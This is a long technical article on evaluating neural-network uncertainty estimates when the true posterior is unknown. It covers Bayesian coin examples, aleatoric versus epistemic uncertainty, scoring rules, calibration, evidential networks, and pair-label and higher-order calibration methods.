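# Evaluating neural-network uncertainty when the true posterior is unknown

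## What an uncertainty estimate claims

A neural network that classifies photographs returns a probability for each possible label, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far people can rely on these probabilities. It also tries to supply an estimate of how wrong the probabilities might be. A hospital could use that estimate to send doubtful scans to a radiologist, and a team collecting data could use it to choose which examples to label next.

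A classifier's accuracy is easy to check because a test set contains the correct labels, but ordinary test sets don't contain the correct uncertainties. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell noted that "ground truth" uncertainty is usually not available and used two practical checks instead. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made the stronger claim that nothing like a ground truth exists for the part of uncertainty that comes from a learner's own ignorance. Whether they are right depends on what quantity is being estimated.

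### One coin, two posteriors

For an input x with label y, the true conditional distribution p*(y|x) gives the actual probability of each possible label. Nearly all of the probability is on one label if x is a sharp photograph of a cat, but it may be spread over several if the photograph is blurred. A model's predictive distribution gives the probabilities that the model assigns to the same labels. The two distributions can differ, and most of the difficulty is in finding out by how much.

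A coin is the simplest case because it has only one "input", which anyone can observe repeatedly. Suppose we don't know the coin's probability of heads, and four tosses give three heads. Bayesian inference combines these tosses with a prior, which is a distribution over the possible probabilities of heads, stated before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses under each candidate value α, and it is proportional to α³(1−α). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior.

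One analyst starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every heads probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Updating it means adding the number of heads to the first parameter and the number of tails to the second. The posterior is Beta(4,2), with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.178. A second analyst has handled many coins and expects this one to be roughly fair. She starts from Beta(10,10), which is equivalent to having updated the uniform prior on nine heads and nine tails. Her posterior is Beta(13,11), with a mean of 0.542 and a standard deviation of 0.100.

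Both posteriors are exact, yet one analyst reports almost twice the uncertainty of the other. "The true posterior" of this coin therefore has no meaning until somebody states a prior and a likelihood. The likelihood matters as much as the prior. Both analysts assumed that the coin stays the same from toss to toss. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) raises the case where someone may swap the coin between tosses, and an analyst who allowed for that would get a third posterior from the same four results.

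With enough tosses, the two priors lead to nearly the same estimate. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 0.749 with a standard deviation of 0.022, and the Beta(10,10) prior gives 0.738 with 0.021. A neural network seldom has that much data at any particular input, because inputs rarely repeat.

### From a coin to a network

In a network the unknowns are the weights, written θ, and there can be many millions of them. A Bayesian neural network puts a prior p(θ) on the weights and applies the same rule to the training data D:

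p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

To predict the label of a new input, it averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) call the first factor under the integral the data part and the second the model part. They add that, in general, neither the posterior nor the integral can be computed exactly.

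The term in the first formula that is hard to compute is p(D), which sums prior times likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. The coin had a textbook formula for this sum, but a network has none because its output depends on the weights through many layers of nonlinear functions. Summing over a grid of weight values is also infeasible, since a thousand weights with only two trial values each give about 10^301 grid points.

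Sampling avoids computing p(D), since the term cancels when one compares two weight settings. But the sampler must find all the regions where the posterior has appreciable mass, and there are a great many. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the posterior of a large network as highly multimodal, with barriers of high loss between separate peaks. Some peaks are duplicates (exchanging two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but not the function), but others correspond to functions that differ away from the training data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method, comes closest to an exact answer, although its draws follow the posterior exactly only in the limit of a long run.

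### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may say 50% because she has no idea. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain about the label if one knew p*(y|x). Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing p*(y|x), and more data can in principle reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the two words to an old division between views of probability, as the stable frequency of an event or as a degree of belief; they reached machine learning through risk analysis. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a question about Swahili. A person can only say 50-50 when asked whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili can also only say 50-50 when asked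 whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could remove that uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

The predictive distribution alone does not show whether uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's coin example, a uniform distribution over all possible coins and complete certainty that the coin is fair both give heads a probability of exactly 1/2, because the predictive distribution averages over the possible coins. Any measure of epistemic uncertainty must therefore depend on how much the predictions vary before they are averaged.

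The most common measure uses entropy, written H, which is 0 for a certain outcome and, in bits, 1 for a 50-50 choice between two outcomes. It splits the entropy of the averaged prediction in two:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the mutual information between the label and the weights, is how much learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) set out this split for Bayesian neural networks and a parallel one for variance.

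Take a posterior that puts equal weight on just two networks, and an image that is either a cat or a fox.

| Probability of cat from the two networks | Averaged prediction | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three rows give the same prediction and the same total. In the top row, the networks' predictions all indicate that the image is ambiguous, as with the fair coin. In the bottom row, each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, as with the Swahili word.

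Mutual information can also be read as expected regret, which matters for evaluation. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) builds on regret, the expected loss of a prediction at an input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction there. In the middle row, suppose the first network is right and the true probability of cat is 0.9. The expected log loss is then 0.531 bits higher for a prediction of 0.5 than for a prediction of 0.9. If the second network is right, the regret is again 0.531 bits. For a Bayesian model, mutual information exactly equals the log-loss regret expected under the posterior. Under squared loss, the corresponding quantity is the posterior variance of the predicted mean.

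These definitions are less firm than their formulas suggest. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on which features the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when only one feature is measured but separate completely when a second is added. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that researchers use each term for several different quantities. Aleatoric uncertainty, for instance, has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and the expected entropy above. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the expected entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be far off when the dataset is finite. Similarly, a small mutual information shows that the weight settings in this posterior agree,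 but they may agree on something false.

### The estimators that recur

Since nobody can compute a network's posterior, every practical method either approximates it or produces a spread of predictions some other way. Seven of these methods appear repeatedly in evaluations.

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts, five by default in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' recipe, and averages their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout, from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), keeps switching off random units of one trained network at prediction time and measures uncertainty by the spread of predictions over repeated passes. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a version of variational inference that fits a simple distribution over the weights, typically an independent Gaussian for each, as close as possible to the posterior.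 The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. Software such as *laplax* (2025) applies it to a network after training. Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo adds calibrated noise to the ordinary training steps so that the weights approximately sample the posterior instead of settling at one point.

The last two methods need no repeated passes. An evidential network, as in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), outputs an amount of evidence for each class and converts these amounts into a Dirichlet distribution, the many-class version of the Beta. Evidence of 3 for heads and 1 for tails would give the first analyst's Beta(4,2). A spectral-normalized Gaussian-process (SNGP) network, proposed in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*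 (2020), constrains its hidden layers so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in the network's internal representation. The variance of its final layer grows with that distance.

The same standard may not suit all seven methods. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation explicitly approximate a particular posterior, so it is fair to ask how close they come. Gal and Ghahramani also derive dropout as an approximation, but to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a different model from the Bayesian neural network an evaluator might have in mind. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the training data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. They offered their own ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Other researchers have since interpreted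 ensemble members as rough draws from different peaks of the posterior, and in line with that interpretation, people routinely compute mutual information across five networks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this quantity is fundamentally Bayesian and requires the parameters to be random.

### Three targets

An evaluator could hold an uncertainty estimate to any of three standards.

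The first is p*(y|x) itself, the natural target for a predictive distribution. A model that matched it everywhere would make the best possible probabilistic forecasts. It is not a target for epistemic uncertainty, because someone who knows p*(y|x) has none. A model may also match it at some input by luck, even with very little data.

The second target is the exact posterior of a stated model. The evaluator fixes a prior and a likelihood, then checks whether a method reproduces the posterior that follows from them. This tests the inference but not the model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted early on that the quality of a Bayesian network's uncertainty depends both on how good the approximation is and on whether the prior is "correct", and that priors chosen for convenience can give unreasonable results.

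The third is the predictor's actual error, its regret, at the given input. Someone deciding whether to act on a prediction would presumably most want to know this.

The coin shows how much these can differ. If heads is scored as 1 and tails as 0, the regret of a forecast under squared loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability of heads. The posterior variance is the regret each analyst expects.

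| Prior | Forecast of heads | Expected regret | Actual regret if the coin is fair | Actual regret if heads has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.542 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

Both analysts are perfect against the second target, whatever the coin's bias. The analyst with the fair-coin prior looks better against the third target if the coin is fair, because she expects less error than her colleague and makes less. If heads has probability 0.7, she still expects less error but makes over twenty times as much. Her posterior is the same in both cases, and she has calculated it correctly.

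Exact inference gives uncertainty estimates that are accurate on average when the prior and likelihood match the process that generated the data. If someone drew many coins with heads probabilities spread uniformly between 0 and 1, tossed each four times and kept those that gave three heads, the first analyst's regret over those coins would average 0.032, as expected. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) states the general condition: a predictor's posterior coincides with the one that the data-generating process induces only under exact inference with the data-generating prior and likelihood. For real data such as photographs of cats, nobody knows what prior over network weights, if any, generated the data.

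Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty should estimate. Paplhám and colleagues treat mutual information and related measures as estimates of the actual regret and propose grading them on how well they identify it. Wizgall and colleagues object that actual regret can be tiny in a region with hardly any data because the predictor happened to guess well there, which the learner could not know. The learner ought to report high uncertainty in that case, but grading against actual regret would penalize it for doing so. They prefer posterior risk, which is the predictor's loss averaged over all the truths that remain plausible given the data. Their objection seems right about what a learner can know, but actual error still matters in practice, and the averaging again requires a prior.

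### Why an ordinary dataset settles none of them

A typical dataset pairs each input with one label, which for the first target is like a single coin toss. A photograph labelled "cat" is consistent with a p*(y|x) of 0.99 for cat, and also with one of 0.6. Bengs and colleagues note that one observation at a point is not enough, in principle, to estimate a probability there. Learning still works because methods assume that nearby inputs have similar label probabilities, which is reasonable but also the kind of assumption an evaluator would want to test. Pan, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation, because judging an estimate requires the truth, which can only be approximated with other estimates.

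The posterior is even harder to observe, because it isn't a property of the data. Learning a distribution over label probabilities the way one learns a distribution over labels would require several draws of the probability vector at the same input. Bengs and colleagues argue that such data cannot exist, because p*(y|x) is constant at a given input. They conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which partly determines the amount of uncertainty in the result. Their conclusion applies exactly to the coin example. It still allows a narrower kind of ground truth, which is the posterior under a prior and likelihood that the evaluator has stated.

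Regret fails for the same reason as the first target, since calculating it requires p*(y|x). Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the label is "cat", so the log loss is 0.515 bits. The regret is zero if the true probability was 0.7, 0.489 bits if it was 0.3, and the full 0.515 bits if it was 1. The evaluator sees the same label and the same loss in each case. Averaging over many inputs gives a good estimate of the total loss, but not of how much of it a better predictor could have avoided.

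Evaluators therefore work with substitutes:

- held-out labels, pooled over many inputs, which proper scoring rules and calibration measures compare with the stated probabilities;
- synthetic problems in which a formula gives p*(y|x), the posterior or both;
- long Monte Carlo runs, mostly HMC, that stand in for a network's exact posterior;
- simulation checks that draw the truth from the prior and test whether the inference recovers it with the right frequency;
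- repeated human labels, whose distribution over annotators stands in for p*(y|x);
- downstream tasks, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, abstaining on doubtful ones or choosing what to label next;
- correctness labels for generated text, where a string metric, another model or a person marks each answer right or wrong.

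## What observed labels can test

Suppose an image has label y with probability p*(y), and a forecaster states the probabilities q(y). Log loss charges the forecaster −log q(y) when the label turns out to be y. Averaging over the possible labels, and then adding and subtracting the same term, gives

−Σ p*(y) log q(y) = −Σ p*(y) log p*(y) + Σ p*(y) log [p*(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of p*. The second is the KL divergence from p* to q, the extra loss the forecaster incurs by stating q instead of p*. So

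expected log loss = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ q)

The divergence is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise. Log loss is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss only by stating the true probabilities. Squared error (the Brier score) is also strictly proper. For a label coded as 0 or 1, its expected value is p*(1−p*) + (q−p*)².

When two forecasters predict the same images, their expected losses include the same entropy, which cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The difference in their average losses therefore estimates the difference in their divergences from the true probabilities, even though those probabilities are unknown. Small differences take many labels to detect. If the true probability of cat is always 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 beats one who says 0.75 by only 0.009 bits per image on average. The difference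 on a single image has a standard deviation of 0.166 bits, so about 1,300 labels are needed for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

A single forecaster's average loss includes an unknown amount that no forecaster could avoid. A forecaster that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for every image, in a collection where 70% of the labels are "cat" and the rest "fox", has an average loss of 0.881 bits. If every image is equally ambiguous, with p* = 0.7, this forecast is perfect and none of the loss is avoidable. If 70% of the images are plainly cats and 30% plainly foxes, a better forecaster could avoid all of it. A rival with a loss of 0.5 bits on the same images would prove that at least 0.381 bits were avoidable, but the lack of such a rival wouldn't prove that the loss was unavoidable. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated text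 tasks whose exact probabilities are known.

### Calibration and its measurement

Calibration is a weaker requirement that one can check with labels alone. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases given a probability of 0.6, the event happens 60% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a forecaster is from calibration. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. With many classes, evaluators often compute ECE only for the probability of the top class.

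Take 100 images to which a network gives one of three probabilities of cat.

| Stated probability | Images | Cats expected | Cats observed | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 14 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08. With the same network and labels, merging the 0.2 and 0.6 bins lowers the ECE to 0.02, because the four extra cats in the top row nearly cancel the three missing ones in the second. With a single bin, the ECE is zero, because the predicted probabilities sum to 46 and there were 46 cats.

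Narrow bins cause the opposite problem by inflating ECE. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, observed frequencies differ a little from the stated probabilities by chance. ECE takes absolute values, so these gaps add up instead of cancelling. With 1,000 images spread evenly over ten bins between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.03. With 100 bins, it rises to about 0.1 because each bin has only ten images. Dai and colleagues point out both effects for calibration measures of this kind. An ECE of 0.03 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of bins and images.

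Even if calibration could be measured perfectly, it would leave out most of what makes a forecast useful. If 46% of the images are cats, a forecaster who knows only this base rate and always predicts 0.46 is perfectly calibrated. When every image is unambiguous, this forecaster loses 0.995 bits per image, while one who identifies each image with certainty loses none, yet both have an ECE of zero. In general, the base-rate forecaster's KL divergence equals the mutual information between the input and the label, which is all the information the input carries about the label. Although a small calibration error doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, a small KL divergence does guarantee a small calibration error.

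*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) describes this gap in terms of groups. A calibrated model groups the inputs it treats alike and assigns each group its average p*. The base-rate forecaster puts every input in one group, while a perfect forecaster separates any two inputs with different label probabilities. The error that remains within groups is called the grouping loss. Researchers can find lower bounds for it from ordinary labels, but someone relying on the model would want an upper bound, which is difficult to find.

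### Scoring a distribution over distributions

A single q is not enough to report epistemic uncertainty. The Beta distributions in the coin example were second-order distributions, which assign probabilities to the possible values of p*. A natural idea is to train a network to output such a distribution directly by minimizing a loss on ordinary labels, as already works for first-order probabilities.

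Bengs and colleagues (2022) examined the most direct version, which averages an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution. Suppose this distribution over a coin's heads probability has mean m and variance v. The average squared error is (1−m)² + v for a toss that lands heads and m² + v for tails, so any variance increases the loss. After three heads in four tosses, the exact posterior Beta(4,2) has an average loss of 0.226 on those tosses, while complete certainty that the heads probability is 0.75 has a loss of 0.188. Minimizing this loss therefore produces complete certainty after four tosses just as it does after four million. By Jensen's inequality, the same happens with any strictly convex loss, including log loss.

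Evidential networks counter this collapse with a penalty, usually a multiple λ of the KL divergence from the second-order distribution to a uniform one. The coin shows what the penalty does. With log loss, and the penalty applied to every toss, the best report after a fraction f of heads is

Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1−f)/λ)

With λ = 1/4 and three heads in four tosses, the formula gives Beta(4,2), which is the exact posterior under a uniform prior. But the formula doesn't include the number of tosses, so it still gives Beta(4,2) after 300 heads in 400. Its standard deviation is then 0.178, while the exact posterior's is 0.022. Setting λ to one over the number of tosses would fix this, but Bengs and colleagues object that someone outside the learner would then be controlling its uncertainty. For a network, there is also no obvious number to use, because its inputs rarely repeat.

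The simulations in the same paper only partly fit the formula. With λ fixed, the uncertainty shrank as tosses accumulated, at a rate consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole dataset instead of once per toss. But λ had a large influence. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, raising it from 0.1 to 10 increased the entropy of the reported distribution from 6.5 to 9.7 bits, close to the 9.97 bits of a uniform distribution.

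These results left open whether some cleverer loss might succeed. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could do for second-order reports what log loss does for ordinary ones. The main obstacle takes only a line to derive. Suppose a learner believes the second-order distribution Q but reports R, and a loss L(R, y) compares the report with one label. The loss she expects is

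E over p from Q of [Σ p(y) L(R, y)] = Σ p̄(y) L(R, y)

where p̄ is the average of all the label distributions she considers possible. Her belief affects the right-hand side only through this average. Two learners with the same average therefore expect the same loss from every report they could make, however different their beliefs are. Whatever report is best for one is also best for the other, so no loss can make honesty the unique best policy for both. There is no strictly proper scoring rule for second-order distributions when the evaluation uses one label at a time.

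The theorem as printed also excludes scoring rules that are merely proper, meaning that an honest report is among the best but may tie with others. That seems too strong. With two classes, the squared error of the average prediction p̄ meets the theorem's first set of conditions and is proper in this weaker sense. It depends only on the report's mean, so reports with the same mean but different spreads tie. The practical conclusion still holds, because a rule with such ties gives a learner no reason to report the right spread.

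The argument holds for any network, optimizer or amount of data. It does not show that second-order distributions are meaningless or that Bayesian ones are wrong. An analyst who applies Bayes' rule to a stated prior gets a spread from the calculation, without needing a loss that rewards it. However, the analyst cannot use single labels to check whether that spread is right.

### What this means for evidential networks

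*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) examines where an evidential network's spread comes from and distinguishes two families of training loss. Outer losses average the loss over the second-order distribution, which pushes that distribution to concentrate at a single point. Inner losses average the probabilities first, then compute one loss for the result. For classification, inner losses leave the spread undetermined. In a coin toss, for example, Beta(4,2), Beta(40,20) and Beta(0.4,0.2) all give heads a probability of 0.667, so they have the same loss on every toss.

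To test this, Jürgens and colleagues compared the spread with the distribution of predictions that an ordinary network would make if retrained many times on fresh datasets of the same size. This distribution is easy to approximate in a simulation. They drew inputs between 0 and 0.5, with a label probability that followed a sine curve between 0.5 and 0.9, and trained a small network on each of 100 datasets. They then compared the resulting band of predictions with the bands from evidential networks of the same architecture.

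Without a penalty, the outer loss gave a band almost as narrow as a single line. Adding a penalty widened the band, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there was no training data. None of the six penalty strengths tested, from 0 to 0.5, brought the distance to the reference close to zero. In a further experiment, 40 networks were trained on the same 1,000 examples from different random starts. With the outer loss, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, and with the inner loss, they varied widely from one start to the next.

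Jürgens and colleagues call the penalty an "uncertainty budget" because its strength fixes the total uncertainty over the training points, and the network can only distribute that total among them. Their experiments suggest a stronger result than their theorem, which proves only that some penalty strength gives the wrong answer at some input, not that every strength does. They also acknowledge that the reference is a choice. It depends on the architecture, loss and optimizer of the ordinary network, and it measures how much predictions vary between datasets. If all the retrained networks make the same mistake, the band around their predictions will be narrow and wrong.

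Evidential networks have produced good results in practice, particularly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues argue that such tasks only require ranking inputs by uncertainty, and that the ranking can be correct even when the uncertainty values are arbitrary. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion after extensive experiments on real-world datasets. They interpret these methods as out-of-distribution detectors that work despite poor uncertainty estimates. To improve the estimates, they suggest incorporating uncertainty about the model itself, which requires more computation. This gives the spread a source other than the penalty, but checking it still requires more than one label per input.

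### Two coins

The limitation comes from looking at labels one at a time. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a pair of coins to show how to get past it. One coin is known to be fair. The other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which, and both sides are equally likely. The right prediction for the next toss of either coin is 50% heads. If an evaluator tosses many coins of one kind once each, about half will land heads, whichever kind they are.

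Two tosses of each coin are enough to separate them.

| Result of two tosses | Fair coin | Coin with one unknown side |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each column is a joint prediction, which assigns probabilities to combinations of labels instead of to each label separately. A Bayesian network makes one for two inputs by averaging a product over its posterior:

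p(y₁, y₂|x₁, x₂, D) = ∫ p(y₁|x₁, θ) p(y₂|x₂, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The two labels are independent for any fixed weights θ, but usually become dependent after averaging over θ, because the first label carries information about θ, and θ affects the second. Multiplying two separately averaged predictions discards both this dependence and the epistemic uncertainty.

Log loss can score joint predictions as well as single ones. For ten tosses of a coin with either two heads or two tails, a forecaster who treats each toss as an independent 50-50 chance loses 10 bits, while one who gives probability 0.5 to ten heads and 0.5 to ten tails loses 1 bit. On the Neural Testbed, a collection of synthetic classification problems, Osband and colleagues found that methods with nearly identical scores on single labels could differ clearly when scored on ten labels together.

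The inputs in a joint prediction may all be different, so an ordinary test set is enough to compute the score. But a good score on one dataset may reflect a lucky guess. Suppose the evaluator has just one coin of the second kind and it lands heads every time. Someone who was certain of heads from the start gets the best score, despite having no grounds for certainty. Someone who reports their uncertainty honestly gets the best score only on average over many coins. An evaluator can generate as many problems as needed in a synthetic testbed, but a real dataset has only one p*.

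### Predicting labels in pairs

Johnson and colleagues found a way to use groups of images within a single dataset that a model cannot distinguish from one another. The values of p* vary within such a group, and two independent labels for every image make it possible to measure how much.

They call a model second-order calibrated if it reports, for each group of inputs that it treats alike, both the average p* and the covariance of p* within the group. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels. For a single label value the proof is short. If a calibrated model gives label y with probability p̂(y), that is the group average of p*(y), and the probability it gives to seeing y twice is the group average of p*(y)². Subtracting the square of the first from the second leaves the variance. They write it as

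V(y) = p̂(y) × [p̂(y|y) − p̂(y)]

where p̂(y|y) is the probability of y as the second label once the model has received y as the first. For heads on the fair coin this gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the one-sided coin it gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true probability is indeed always 0.5 away from the prediction. The paper's title comes from comparing the model to a student who peeks at another's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

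Pairs also make regret measurable. Score a binary label as 0 or 1, let the forecast be q, and multiply the errors on the two labels. Because the labels are independent given the input,

E[(Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q)] = (p* − q)²

The right-hand side is the regret under squared loss. With one label per input, the evaluator could measure only the sum of this regret and p*(1−p*). A single product is a very noisy estimate, but the average over a test set converges to the average regret, with no assumption about the form of p*. Johnson and colleagues use such products to correct a model whose variance estimates are wrong. They divide each product by the model's estimated variance, average the ratios over held-out pairs, and rescale the estimated variances by an upper confidence limit on this average. The resulting intervals contain p* with a stated probability over random inputs, even if the model is badly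 calibrated. The intervals can be wide. For example, an estimated standard deviation of 0.05 that needs no correction gives a 95% interval of about ±0.22.

Johnson and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with more than 50 human labels each. They trained networks on two randomly chosen labels at a time and used all of an image's labels to approximate p*, its true label distribution. The competing methods received the same two labels as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, the researchers added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. If a method's uncertainty is right on average, its predicted variance should match its actual squared error.

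| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (8 networks) | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

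The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task while its predicted variance stayed the same, because its members' predictions were worse but still about as close to one another as before. Pair prediction tracked this increase in error, and its SNGP version matched the ensemble's 94.9% accuracy on the original task. The comparison favours pair prediction, which is trained to predict the quantity in the table, whereas an ensemble has no way to detect errors that all its members share. All the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show how pair prediction behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Some of the pair networks overfitted and produced impossible negative variances until Johnson and colleagues added a penalty against them.

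The idea was also tested on text, using a small language model trained on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. The ratio p̂(y)/p̂(y|y) serves as a confidence score. For a calibrated model, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on how often the model produces a statement that the true process never would. Asked about digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned, the model gave "That's the number six" a confidence of 0.29. The limit mostly held, but some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers had ratios of 10,000 or more. Calibration is evidently much harder to achieve over pairs of whole sentences than over pairs of ten image classes.

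### More than two labels

Two labels per input reveal the mean and variance of p* within a group, but not the rest of its distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to any number of labels. A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all inputs for which it reports a given second-order distribution, the true values of p* follow that distribution. In the paper's example, a model sees an X-ray and predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. If the model's uncertainty is aleatoric, two doctors should disagree on half of such scans, whereas if the scans are a mixture of clear cases that the model can't tell apart, the doctors should always agree.

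Under higher-order calibration, the entropy split from the previous section has a testable meaning. The expected entropy equals the true entropy of the labels, averaged over the inputs in the group. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence from each input's p* to the group average. Both equalities hold even if the prior or the model is incorrect, and an evaluator can apply the same test to a Bayesian network or an ensemble.

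Checking higher-order calibration exactly requires knowing the true label distribution p*. With k independent labels per input, one can check whether the model predicts the right distribution of label counts. For k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and for k = 2 it is Johnson and colleagues' version. A model that passes this check for k labels is within C/(2√k) of full higher-order calibration, where C is the number of classes. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all classes, so it is at most 2. The bound is useful for two classes and 100 labels, where it is 0.1, but not for ten classes and 50 labels, where it is 0.71.

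Some quantities can be estimated with far fewer labels. Measuring a binary label's aleatoric uncertainty by 4p*(1−p*) instead of entropy takes only two labels per input. The two labels disagree with probability 2p*(1−p*), so doubling the disagreement rate gives the estimate. Entropy isn't a polynomial in p*, so approximating it closely takes more labels.

Ahdritz and colleagues also give a simple way to make an existing classifier higher-order calibrated. The method groups inputs by the classifier's prediction, collects k labels for each input in a calibration set, and reports the observed collection of label frequencies as the second-order distribution for the group. The number of inputs their guarantee requires grows quickly with the number of classes. With ten labels per input, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is about 2,100 per group for two classes and nearly 13 million for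 ten. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and on CIFAR-10H Ahdritz and colleagues calibrated with only 5,000 images in 100 groups. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving as k rose beyond 2. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly ones people found easy, such as objects seen from odd angles.

Higher-order calibration, like ordinary calibration, doesn't require a model to be informative. A model that ignores its input can put every image in one group and report the overall distribution of p*. It would be perfectly higher-order calibrated, but it would report high epistemic uncertainty even about images that other models classify easily. An evaluator therefore still needs a proper scoring rule. The definition also makes epistemic uncertainty depend on how a model groups inputs from one source, so it gives no guarantee for inputs from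 other sources.

The larger obstacle is getting more than one label for the same input. Several doctors can read the same scan, and a large model used to train a smaller one can answer the same question a hundred times. But whether a patient recovers can be observed only once, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be applied to such outcomes.

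## Synthetic problems with a computable answer

An evaluator who writes the program that generates the labels knows p*(y|x) and can draw as many labels as needed at every input. For some small problems, a formula also gives the exact posterior, so the evaluator can compare a method's output with a correct answer rather than other estimates. Researchers have done this with infinitely wide networks, small transformers on artificial sequence tasks, and random classification problems in two dimensions.

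### Infinitely wide networks

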